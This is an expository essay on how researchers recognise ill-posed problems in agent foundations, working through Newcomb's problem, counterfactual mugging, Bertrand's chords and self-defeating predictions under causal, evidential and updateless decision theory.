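# Ill-posed problems in agent foundations and how researchers recognise them

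## What a decision problem is and how it can lack an answer

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of ideal reasoning and choice, especially for agents that are part of the environment they reason about. It draws on decision theory, probability and mathematical logic. Much of the work uses puzzles that briefly describe a situation in which an agent must choose, often one involving an accurate predictor or a copy of the agent. Some of these puzzles have gone unsolved for years, and researchers disagree about whether the answers are merely unknown or the questions themselves are defective. A problem is ill-posed when its statement does not determine an answer, either because it leaves something out or because its assumptions conflict. Recognising this early helps researchers decide whether to keep looking for an answer or revise the question.

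### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem is a description of a situation, the available actions and the payoffs, from which a best choice should follow. Textbooks lay it out as a table in which the rows are actions and the columns are states, the ways the world might be that affect the result. Each cell holds an outcome and its utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent assigns probabilities to the states, and the expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by those probabilities. An answer is the action with the highest expected utility, or several actions if they tie.

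Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to the student after studying and 5 without it; failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 without it. Not studying gives the better outcome whether the student passes or fails. But studying raises the chance of passing from 20% to 90%. The expected value of studying is therefore (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6, so the student should study. To find the answer, one has to know both the payoffs and how the states (here, passing or failing) depend on the actions, and philosophers disagree about which kind of dependence should count.

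### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that exposes this disagreement, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Writers on agent foundations usually call the predictor in such puzzles Omega, as in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*. Omega examines an agent, predicts its choice, and sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. The agent knows all of this except the prediction, and then takes either the opaque box or both.

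Suppose that Omega is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about results. An EDT agent therefore uses the probability of each state given the act, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out the sums:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- both boxes: (0.1 × $1,001,000) + (0.9 × $1,000) = $101,000

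An EDT agent takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would cause the best results. Nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the opaque box, so a CDT agent uses the same probability, p, that the box is full for both acts:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (p × $1,000,000) + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p.

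The two calculations differ in how the agent imagines an act. A counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if something false were true. A CDT agent asks a counterfactual question about each act and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the contents of the box. An EDT agent treats the act as something it has just learned and revises its other beliefs to fit. Schwarz's textbook illustrates the difference with Germany's wartime attempts to build nuclear weapons. If Germany had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the weapons. But if we suppose that Germany did succeed, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented their use, since we know that Hitler did not use them.

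A third theory changes what the agent chooses between. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe, and a prior is the set of probabilities the agent starts from before it observes anything. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described in the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, is the view that one should follow the policy that looked best before one made any observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

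EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E runs over the possible courses of events, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E, in advance, on the supposition that it implements f. The agent finds the best f once. After that it only looks up what f prescribes for the observation it receives.

In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent sees nothing informative before choosing, so its policy is either "one box" or "both". A UDT agent takes one box because Omega's prediction is correlated with its policy. The theories diverge further if both boxes are transparent. Someone who can see the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and Neal reports that advocates of both EDT and CDT widely consider this rational. A UDT agent compares policies before looking. If Omega is right 90% of the time, "one box whatever I see" is worth $900,000 on average and "both boxes whatever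 I see" only $101,000. An agent that adopts the better of these two policies takes one box even when it can see that taking both would give it $1,000 more.

### Hadamard's conditions, and what becomes of them

Early in the twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, there is only one, and a small change in the data produces only a small change in the solution. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well posed problem* still uses these three conditions. A problem that fails any of them is ill-posed. Each condition has a counterpart for decision problems, with some adjustment.

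Existence means that at least one act is rational according to the decision theory being used, so it can fail under one theory and hold under another. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will wait for him there. If the man leans towards Aleppo, he should expect Death there, so CDT recommends staying in Damascus, but if he leans towards Damascus, it recommends Aleppo. CDT in its simple form thus seems to rule out both options. Under EDT the two acts tie, because each is equally strong evidence that he will meet Death, so either is rational. A missing answer may therefore come from a flaw in the theory rather than the problem, and one should try more than one theory before blaming the problem.

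Uniqueness has to be read more loosely for decision problems, because a tie between two acts is harmless. The problem is ambiguous in a harmful way if a reader can fill in its missing details in several ways, all consistent with its statement, that lead to different acts.

Stability is the least obvious of the three. For an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem, Neal puts the tipping point at an accuracy of 50.05%, where both acts are worth $500,500. At 50.04% the agent should take both boxes and at 50.06% only one, but the wrong choice that close to the tipping point loses only about $200 on average out of half a million. Any choice between separate options has a tipping point like this, so stability should mean that small errors in the data make little difference to how well the agent does. An answer that held only at exactly 100% accuracy would be more worrying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia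 of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, some theorists find one-boxing plainly rational if the prediction is certain to be right, while defenders of CDT reply that certainty does not change the character of the problem. Anyone who would switch to one-boxing only at certainty is relying on an idealisation that real predictors may never match.

A problem that fails one of the conditions may still be solvable. According to TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness*, mathematicians regarded ill-posed problems as pathological for nearly half a century, until Andrey Tikhonov developed a systematic theory for solving them between the 1940s and the 1960s. His approach singles out a stable answer by adding an assumption, such as that the solution is smooth.

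### Bertrand's chords

A puzzle from probability theory shows how much can hang on such an addition. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord, drawn at random across a circle, is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. Three ways of drawing the chord all seem fair:

- Pick the chord's distance from the centre uniformly. The chord is long enough if that distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
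- Pick the two endpoints uniformly on the circumference. Place a corner of the triangle at the first endpoint; the second must then land on the far third of the circumference, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick the chord's midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle. The midpoint must fall inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that none of the three was false, none was correct, and the question was badly posed.

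The physicist Edwin Jaynes disagreed. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor and observed that Bertrand had given neither the circle's size nor its exact position. If the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on either. For the answer not to depend on size, the density of midpoints at distance r from the centre must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q. Uniform endpoints do not fit this form, which eliminates 1/3. Uniform midpoints fit it with q = 2 and uniform distances with q = 1. For the answer not to depend on position either, q must be 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague later tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution.

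Drory (2015) replies that the symmetries do not settle the matter. One can formalise them in different ways, depending on how one imagines the chords being generated, and each of the three classical answers then follows from Jaynes's own principle. This seems right about Bertrand's wording. Throwing straws is itself a choice of process, so the experiment supports the answer for straws but cannot show what "at random" meant. Jaynes also conceded that his method sometimes gives no answer. Suppose that a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and someone asks how probable it is that at least three-quarters of it is wine. He suggested that this problem leaves so much open that no distribution could respect every symmetry at once.

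Jaynes's advice to presume that a problem has an answer until somebody proves otherwise, and to check whether the answer could depend on anything the statement leaves open, also applies to decision problems. In Newcomb's problem, the answer doesn't depend on the colour of the boxes, but it may depend on how Omega makes its prediction. Neal argues that a CDT agent should take both boxes if Omega relies on statistical patterns among people. If Omega instead runs a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts, Neal argues that the agent should take one box, because it cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and a simulated choice does cause the box to be full or empty. If Neal is right, the usual statement of the problem omits a detail that a CDT agent needs.

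### Four conditions that look alike

A puzzle on which nobody can agree may be underspecified, inconsistent, unsolved or disputed, and the remedy differs in each case.

A problem is underspecified if readers can fill in its missing details in different ways and get different answers. The phrase "Omega is highly accurate" leaves such a gap. As Neal recounts, the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that a high overall success rate need not mean a high success rate for each choice. Suppose that 99 people in every 100 take both boxes and Omega predicts "both" for everyone. Omega is right 99% of the time, yet everyone who takes one box finds it empty, and even an EDT agent should now take both. Neal repairs this by stipulating the same accuracy for both choices, as the calculations above did. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue more broadly that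 the arguments for one box and for two assume different probabilistic links between choice and prediction. Neal replies that one of their readings makes the prediction independent of the choice, which removes the predictive skill that defines Omega.

A problem is inconsistent when no situation satisfies all its assumptions, and adding detail cannot fix it. An example is the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem with an infallible Omega and an agent that will take both boxes if it sees the million and only one if it does not. If Omega predicts one box, it puts in the million and the agent takes both. If Omega predicts both, it puts in nothing and the agent takes one. Omega is wrong either way, so the assumptions cannot all hold. Some philosophers have suspected a similar conflict in the standard Newcomb problem.

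An unsolved problem has an answer that nobody has found. If Omega offers $100 to anyone who can say whether some extremely remote digit of π is odd or even, mathematics already fixes which reply wins, even if no one has computed the digit. (How an agent that cannot compute it should bet is a separate question, and a harder one to state.)

That leaves problems that are well-posed but disputed because people hold different standards of rationality. In Newcomb's problem, once the predictor's accuracy is specified for each choice, the two camps agree on the arithmetic but not on what to choose. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers reply that the problem rewards irrationality. In an analogy from Schwarz's textbook that supports their reply, business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but flying business class would not make anyone rich. The same kind of dispute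 arises in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, which reviews a close relative of UDT. In one example, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under functional decision theory, the person should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, but grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

It is not always easy to tell whether a problem is disputed or underspecified. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without defining "better". He proposes measuring a theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker could make a whole population adopt it. The ranking then depends on how much more often Omega would predict "both boxes" if everyone switched from EDT to CDT. With the usual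 sums of money, CDT does better if the increase is below 0.1 percentage points, and EDT does better if it is above. The standard story does not specify the size of the increase. Part of what looks like a dispute about rationality may therefore come from this missing number, though people could still reject Sjölander's measure.

There is a similar doubt about whether UDT answers the same question as EDT and CDT. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski describes and rejects the view that these theories need not compete because UDT concerns the best policy while EDT and CDT concern the best act. Anyone who accepts this view should expect a puzzle to stay ambiguous until its author says whether the answer should be an act or a policy.

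### Agents inside their environment

So far this section has treated the agent as separate from the problem, choosing a row from a table. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters to show what this assumes. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to results, try out inputs in his head and choose the best. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is like Alexei. It can consider every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments contains it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and the action she takes is itself a fact about it.

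For Emmy, the table can include outcomes that cannot occur. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider two identical deterministic programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector receives 3 and the other program 0. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the other's cooperation and compares 2p for cooperating with 2p + 1 for defecting, so it defects. But identical programs give identical outputs, so only two of the table's four cells can occur, and the CDT calculation averages over all four. Soares and Fallenstein favour cooperation, though they acknowledge that many decision theorists defend defecting even against a perfect copy.

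The difficulty arises even without copies. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it took another means asking about something logically impossible. In standard logic every conclusion follows from an impossibility, so there is no formal reason to prefer one answer to another. Soares and Fallenstein therefore call both CDT and UDT underspecified. To apply CDT, someone must draw a causal diagram with a single point for the agent's action, although an accurate description of the agent would show only transistors or neurons. UDT requires someone to say when two pieces of code, perhaps in different programming languages, count as the same algorithm. They add that it is unclear whether their questions about impossible suppositions are meaningful. Most of the puzzles in agent foundations arise from Emmy's position, which is one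 reason researchers in the field so often suspect that a problem is ill-posed.

A researcher who suspects that a decision problem is ill-posed can start with the easiest check, writing the problem out in full, including the prior and the moment at which the agent chooses. Counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for money after a coin toss has gone against the agent, is a good puzzle to practise on. The researcher can then look for inconsistency by checking whether the predictor can exist and whether an agent with the stated beliefs could ever be in the situation described. If the problem passes these checks, the fault may lie in the agent's way of reasoning, as in the five-and-ten problem, where a seemingly sensible program takes a $5 bill over a $10 one. Puzzles about mathematical knowledge need two further checks, on whether the ideals of reasoning are consistent with each other and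 on which assumption determines the answer when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. After that, the researcher can try replacing the single choice with a problem about learning over many choices, and finally has to decide whether the formalisation, the mathematical definition meant to capture the informal question, is worth keeping.

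## Stating counterfactual mugging in full

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) poses the following problem. Omega tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. Omega is honest and can work out what the agent would have done. Should the agent pay?

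### Before the toss and after it

Before the toss, each result has a probability of one half:

- a policy of paying if asked: (0.5 × −$100) + (0.5 × $10,000) = $4,950
- a policy of refusing if asked: $0

After the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

A UDT agent pays because it follows the policy with the higher expected value before the toss. CDT and EDT agents take the result into account first and refuse, because paying at that point neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. The theories can disagree even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a for either policy, the expected value before the toss is $5,000a − $50 for a policy of paying and $5,000(1 − a) for a policy of refusing, so paying is better whenever Omega's accuracy is above 50.5%.

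Nesov adds details that remove the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused. It will never meet Omega again, so it cannot pay in the hope of winning next time. The coin is also deterministic, so no one can suppose that half of the agent's copies are collecting $10,000 elsewhere, even if every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds.

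If the problem is stated without such details, people answer a different question. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a lottery with two tickets left, at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. A neighbour buys one for you while you are out, picks the wrong one, and asks you for the $100. Paying seems right, but other commenters noted that it also preserves a friendship and encourages similar favours, neither of which is a reason to pay Omega. According to the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega made such offers regularly. The wiki also reports general agreement that an agent that can commit in advance to paying should do so. The dispute is only about whether an agent that made no such commitment should pay.

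### The same problem as a card game

Some people feel that Omega's offer is a trick. Scott Garrabrant prefers a card game in which the agent creates the dilemma by trying to keep a secret. Demski and Garrabrant treat this game as equivalent to Nesov's problem. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob is in another room and cannot read her face, but he is good at working out how she plays. He then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

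Bob does best by being honest. If he believes that the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Alice simply wants p to be as low as possible. She has four policies:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show low, hide high | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
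| Hide low, show high | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show both | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

If Alice always hides her card, Bob learns nothing and states one half. Under any other policy he can tell which card she has, even when she hides it, so he states 0 or 1.

Now suppose that Alice will play only once and has drawn a low card. She loses nothing if she shows it and 25 cents if she hides it. But if the card had been high, a policy of hiding low cards would have saved her 75 cents. The 25 cents correspond to the $100 Omega asks for, and the 75 cents to the $10,000.

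### What the root of the tree represents

Michele Campolo's *Decision Theory is multifaceted* uses the card game to argue that the usual statement of the problem is underspecified. Campolo draws the game as a tree. At the root, chance deals a high or a low card, then Alice's choices branch off, and each path ends in a loss. Unusually, her loss on the high branch depends on what she would do on the low branch. Averaging the losses from the root favours hiding the card. But the story begins with Alice already holding a low card, and it is not obvious why the high branch should still matter to her.

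Campolo's main complaint is that nobody has said what the root represents. In the advice to minimise expected loss "from the start", the start could be the moment of decision, when Alice has already seen her card. It could also be her first conscious moment, the earliest data she has, or even the beginning of the universe, since the universe we observe might be one result of a random process.

The choice among these dates matters less than it seems, because the calculation uses only what the agent knows at the root. In the coin version, let t be the probability that the agent assigns to tails there. The paying policy is then worth

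(1 − t) × $10,000 − t × $100,

which is $4,950 when t is one half and −$100 when t is 1. It is positive as long as t is below 100/101, or about 99%. An agent that is less sure of tails than that should pay, whether the root lies a minute or billions of years in the past. What the statement needs is therefore a prior. Putting the root very early does not supply one, because the coin is deterministic: a prior that included the exact initial state of the universe and all its laws would already make tails certain. Somebody has to say how much the agent knows. (This becomes harder still when a mathematical fact replaces the coin.)

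The prior also has to cover other predictors that the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that the agent meets No-mega with probability n and Omega otherwise. Refusing is worth $10,000 × n and paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − n), so paying is better only if n is below about 33%. Another commenter asked why the agent may dismiss No-mega because it knows it has met Omega, but may not use its knowledge that the coin landed tails. Whoever states the problem therefore has to say which facts the prior includes.

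How Omega makes its prediction can matter, as it did in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that, when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent being told that it landed tails. If an agent that hears "tails" thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950 even under CDT.

Campolo separately worries that it is unclear how choosing a policy differs from taking an action. If the root is the moment at which the agent settles on a policy, then choosing a policy looks like one more thing the agent does. It is also unclear when the agent may change its policy, whether that change is an action, and why there are just two levels, policy and action. If the agent is a program, one could also ask what selects the code that selects its policy. Campolo thinks this vagueness also undermines attempts to compare decision theories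 on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma, because it is unclear what counts as its behaviour.

In *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) distinguishes between the viewpoint from which an agent evaluates its policies and any plan it made earlier. Three kinds of agent might hear about Omega's game before the toss. A naive agent approves of paying but refuses when the time comes. A sophisticated agent foresees its own refusal, so it would sign the contract with the third party. A resolute agent plans to pay and keeps to the plan. All three need advance warning, which Nesov's agent does not get. An updateless agent can choose its policy when Omega asks for the money, because it evaluates policies from a viewpoint before the observation even if it made no plan before the observation. This answers the question about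 timing, but it gives no reason for the agent to adopt the earlier viewpoint.

### Whether paying and refusing answer different questions

Perhaps both answers are right because they answer different questions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) distinguishes a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the rules an agent should follow in practice. In chess, for example, checkmate is the standard for winning, but players do better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill reads functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, mainly as a theory of the best decision procedure. On that reading, it does not compete with CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly.

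MacAskill's own suggestion, global CDT, applies the standard of CDT to everything, including acts, rules and characters. The prisoner's dilemma is the general form of the game in which two programs cooperate or defect. MacAskill thinks that defecting in it can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell who is a cooperator.

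Cole Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* makes a similar division. In the sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth explains that action theory concerns the best action, while policy theory concerns the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly. Agent theory concerns the best agent to build physically, taking into account the limits on its computing power. Wyeth thinks this division makes the debate over whether CDT or EDT is better look silly, though he expects agent theory to eventually settle it. Demski, drawing on conversations, says the philosopher Daniel Herrmann separates UDT from CDT and EDT along similar lines.

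Applied to counterfactual mugging, the view would be that the agent should have been the sort that pays, but that its best act now is to refuse. This has some appeal because both calculations are correct, but the difference between acts and policies doesn't explain why their answers differ. "Pay if asked" is a policy, and it too is worth −$100 to anyone who evaluates it knowing that the coin landed tails. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) raises a version of this problem for global CDT. If the coin is deterministic, heads was never possible, so once the agent knows the result, even an assessment of its whole character gives it no credit for the $10,000. The two answers come from different values of t, so someone who asks for the best policy still has to specify what the agent knows.

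MacAskill also doubts that the prior is the right standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Judging by your prior seems to mean choosing avocado. Demski replied in a comment that the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. A UDT agent can respond to evidence, and here it chooses as an ordinary agent would. In the mugging it chooses differently because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

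Demski replies more fully to the two-questions view in *Coherent Care* (2026), with an argument based on what an agent is. An animal's heart, teeth and skin all serve the same life, and Demski thinks a shared purpose similarly unites an agent's many choices. Good advice should serve that purpose and not set the agent's choices against one another. CDT's advice about the mugging looks bad by this standard. Under CDT, an agent with advance warning should commit to paying, because it would otherwise be advised to refuse later.

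How much this argument proves depends on what counts as a conflict. Under one definition that Demski considers, choices conflict if a different set of choices would be better from the viewpoint of at least one of them and worse from the viewpoint of none. Demski accepts that refusing Omega involves no conflict under this definition, since paying would leave the agent that has seen tails $100 worse off. In a sketch that Demski describes as unfinished, an agent that wants money only in the real world may refuse, because its uncertainty about the coin becomes part of its uncertainty about what to care about. An agent whose purpose is to do well on average over both results should pay. The appeal to a shared purpose therefore allows an agent to refuse or requires it to pay, depending on what that purpose is.

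### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Chris Leong and another LessWrong user, Cousin_it, independently devised a variant in which refusing leaves the agent worse off by everyone's standards. Omega, here a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and reports the result. Omega asks the agent for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

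| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

An agent that always refuses because the other result did not happen is certain to get nothing, while one that always pays is certain to get $9,900. In a comment on Campolo's post, Leong recalled being sceptical about paying in Nesov's problem until this variant suggested a reason to care about results that did not occur.

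Campolo was not persuaded. Before the toss, the best policy is to pay on both results. But Campolo argued that once the coin has landed heads, the agent could refuse while remaining the sort of agent that would have paid on tails, and so collect $10,000 instead of $9,900. Leong answered that this is impossible because an agent that decides to refuse after seeing heads would also refuse after seeing tails, and so ends up with nothing. Committing in advance to pay only on tails would bring in $10,000 just half the time. Campolo asked why the agent has to fix a single policy at the beginning and stick to it. Neither convinced the other. Leong ended the thread by remarking that each probably thought the other was confused, and Campolo offered to continue on a call.

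Leong and Campolo were making different assumptions about the agent. An agent that refuses on heads because the coin has already landed has the same reason to refuse on tails. Leong is right about that agent, which can reach only the first two rows of the table. But the statement also allows an agent that treats heads and tails differently, perhaps because someone built it that way, and such an agent collects $10,000 when the coin lands heads. Campolo's option requires this second kind of agent. The original wording leaves open whether the agent's choice on one result reveals its choice on the other, and adding that detail would have settled much of the argument.

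Leong's variant would not settle Nesov's problem. A commenter on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* objected that an EDT agent can also get $9,900 on either result if it believes its two choices are sufficiently correlated. Paying on heads is then evidence that it would have paid on tails, and so that it will actually receive $10,000. This agent need not care about the result that did not happen, so it can pay in Leong's variant and still refuse in Nesov's problem, where the $10,000 is available only on heads. The variant is a good argument against ignoring what one would have done in other circumstances, but a weaker argument for giving up money to benefit a version of oneself that does not exist.

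Leong later wrote *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which Omega asks for $1 and does $1 million of damage to the agent if it predicts that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way. One commenter still refused to pay, saying that the other outcome was not real and so did not matter. Someone replied that Omega would then correctly predict a refusal in that outcome and inflict real damage. The commenter eventually admitted to being unsure who knew what and when, and who would be punished. Leong responded by adding a numbered sequence of events, in which Omega seals its prediction in an envelope before asking for the money.

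### What a complete statement settles

One way to complete Nesov's problem is to say that the agent's prior includes Omega's offer and a fair coin but no rival predictor, that Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do on hearing "tails", and that the agent should maximise its average winnings over both results. The agent should then pay, because paying wins it $4,950 on average. Another way is to say that the agent knows it is not a simulation and should maximise its real-world money given everything it knows. It should then refuse. Both versions are well-posed, and nobody who accepts the stated goal has any reason to dispute the answer. The arguments about when the tree begins, whether No-mega counts and how Omega predicts are all about details that the short version leaves out, so Campolo is right that it is underspecified.

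The statement cannot settle which of the two goals a rational agent should have. Someone who would still refuse to pay after hearing the first version rejects its goal, and more detail about the coin or the predictor will not change that. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski offers a reason to prefer the first goal. On this view, anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite process for putting agents into it, and should judge agents by how well they do under that process. Nesov's story includes a fair toss, so Demski would count both results. This rule is reasonable for comparing designs, because a designer who does not know how the coin will land wants an agent that does well on average. But the agent that Omega is asking for $100 knows how the coin landed, and it can reasonably ask why it should adopt the designer's standard.

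Agents that accept the first goal also face a difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation it might face. An agent smaller than its world will sometimes have to think of new possibilities. If Omega's game is one of them, the agent's prior assigns it no probability, and the agent cannot do the calculation that gave $4,950.

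## Checking that the predictor can exist

Counterfactual mugging has an answer once someone fills in the missing details, because its assumptions do not conflict. Adding detail cannot fix some other puzzles about predictors, often because they combine two idealisations that look harmless on their own but contradict each other: a predictor that is always right and announces its predictions, and an agent that can do the opposite of what it reads.

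In Campolo's post, a perfect predictor studies a person who is about to choose M or N, writes down the letter the person will choose, and hands over the paper. The person reads it and chooses the other letter. Most people could do this, and the perfect predictor would then be wrong whatever it wrote, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

### When an announced prediction can come true

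Perhaps the predictor could announce a probability instead of a letter. Let p be the announced probability that the agent will choose M, and let f(p) be the actual probability that it chooses M after reading the announcement. The announcement is correct if f(p) = p. Such a p is a fixed point of f, so a correct announcement exists only if f has one.

Suppose an agent tends to defy predictions but doesn't always do so. It chooses M 90% of the time if it reads that it has no chance of choosing M, and 40% of the time if it reads that it is certain to choose M. The response is linear in between, so when the predictor announces probability p, the agent chooses M with probability f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The prediction is accurate when p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6, so a predictor that announces 60% is right.

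A fixed point exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0, because f(p) cannot be below 0, and at most zero at p = 1, because f(p) cannot be above 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive.

If f jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose the agent always chooses M when the announced figure is below 50% and always chooses N when it is 50% or more. Then f(p) is 1 for the low figures and 0 for the high ones, so it never equals p. Even the best announcement, 50%, is wrong by 50 percentage points.

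Campolo claims that allowing probabilities does not help, and gives the example of a person who chooses M on reading any mixture of probabilities but chooses N on reading that M is certain. For this person, f(p) is 1 for every p below 1, and f(1) is 0. There is no fixed point, so Campolo is right about this person. But the predictor can get as close as it likes to an accurate announcement. If it announces 99.9%, for example, the true probability is 100%.

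More generally, if the agent is deterministic, f takes only the values 0 and 1. A correct announcement then exists only if the agent would do M when told that M is certain, or N when told that N is certain. If it would defy both predictions, no announced probability is correct either, unless the agent's response is made random enough for f to be continuous. A little randomness may be enough. If the agent that switches at 50% sometimes misreads figures close to 50%, f falls steeply but continuously and has a fixed point near 50%.

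### Public forecasts

Economists faced the same difficulty long before anyone wrote about Omega. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the behaviour it described. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), the answer came in the 1950s. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, which can alter events. They showed that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within bounds and responds continuously to the prediction. Herbert Simon proved a similar result about election forecasts the same year.

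These proofs establish that a correct forecast exists, but they do not give a way to find it. Suppose that f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who announces 90% sees a result of 10%, corrects the forecast to 10%, sees 90%, and can go on like this for ever, even though a forecast of 50% would have been correct. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) point out in *Reflexive Prediction* that their theorem does not depend on a series of corrections catching up with the public's reaction. It does require the forecaster to know f. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast.

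Continuity can also fail in ordinary cases. Scriven (1965) objected in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that an election forecast might have a sudden effect at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a forecast, but 5% of the electorate would desert the candidate if a forecast showed a win. Any forecast above 50% would lead to a result of 47%, and any other forecast would lead to 52%, so no forecast would be correct. If only 1% would desert, a forecast of 51% would come true.

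Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can be accurate on average, even when the response to its forecasts jumps, by choosing its announcements at random. For the agent that switches at 50%, the predictor could toss a coin to decide whether to announce 49.9% or 50.1%. The agent always chooses M after the first figure and N after the second. Over many rounds, the average announcement is 50% and the agent chooses M half the time, so the forecasts are accurate when the two figures are grouped together. They are still useless for predicting the agent's next choice. Perdomo shows that forecasts can meet much stricter versions of this standard and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Meeting such a standard is not enough for the puzzles, which require Omega to be right about one agent on one occasion.

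### An agent that works out the prediction for itself

Scriven argued that a predictor may fail even if it keeps its prediction to itself. He considered a predictor that works from a body of information about an agent. The agent knows this information, can work out what it implies, and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it ends up with. If the information implied that the agent would choose a particular option, the agent would choose a different one. The information must therefore contain a falsehood or imply nothing about the choice. Scriven concluded that some behaviour is unpredictable however much anyone learns about the person. He compared the result to Gödel's theorem that certain mathematical systems always contain unprovable truths, and added that one could easily program a computer to behave in this way.

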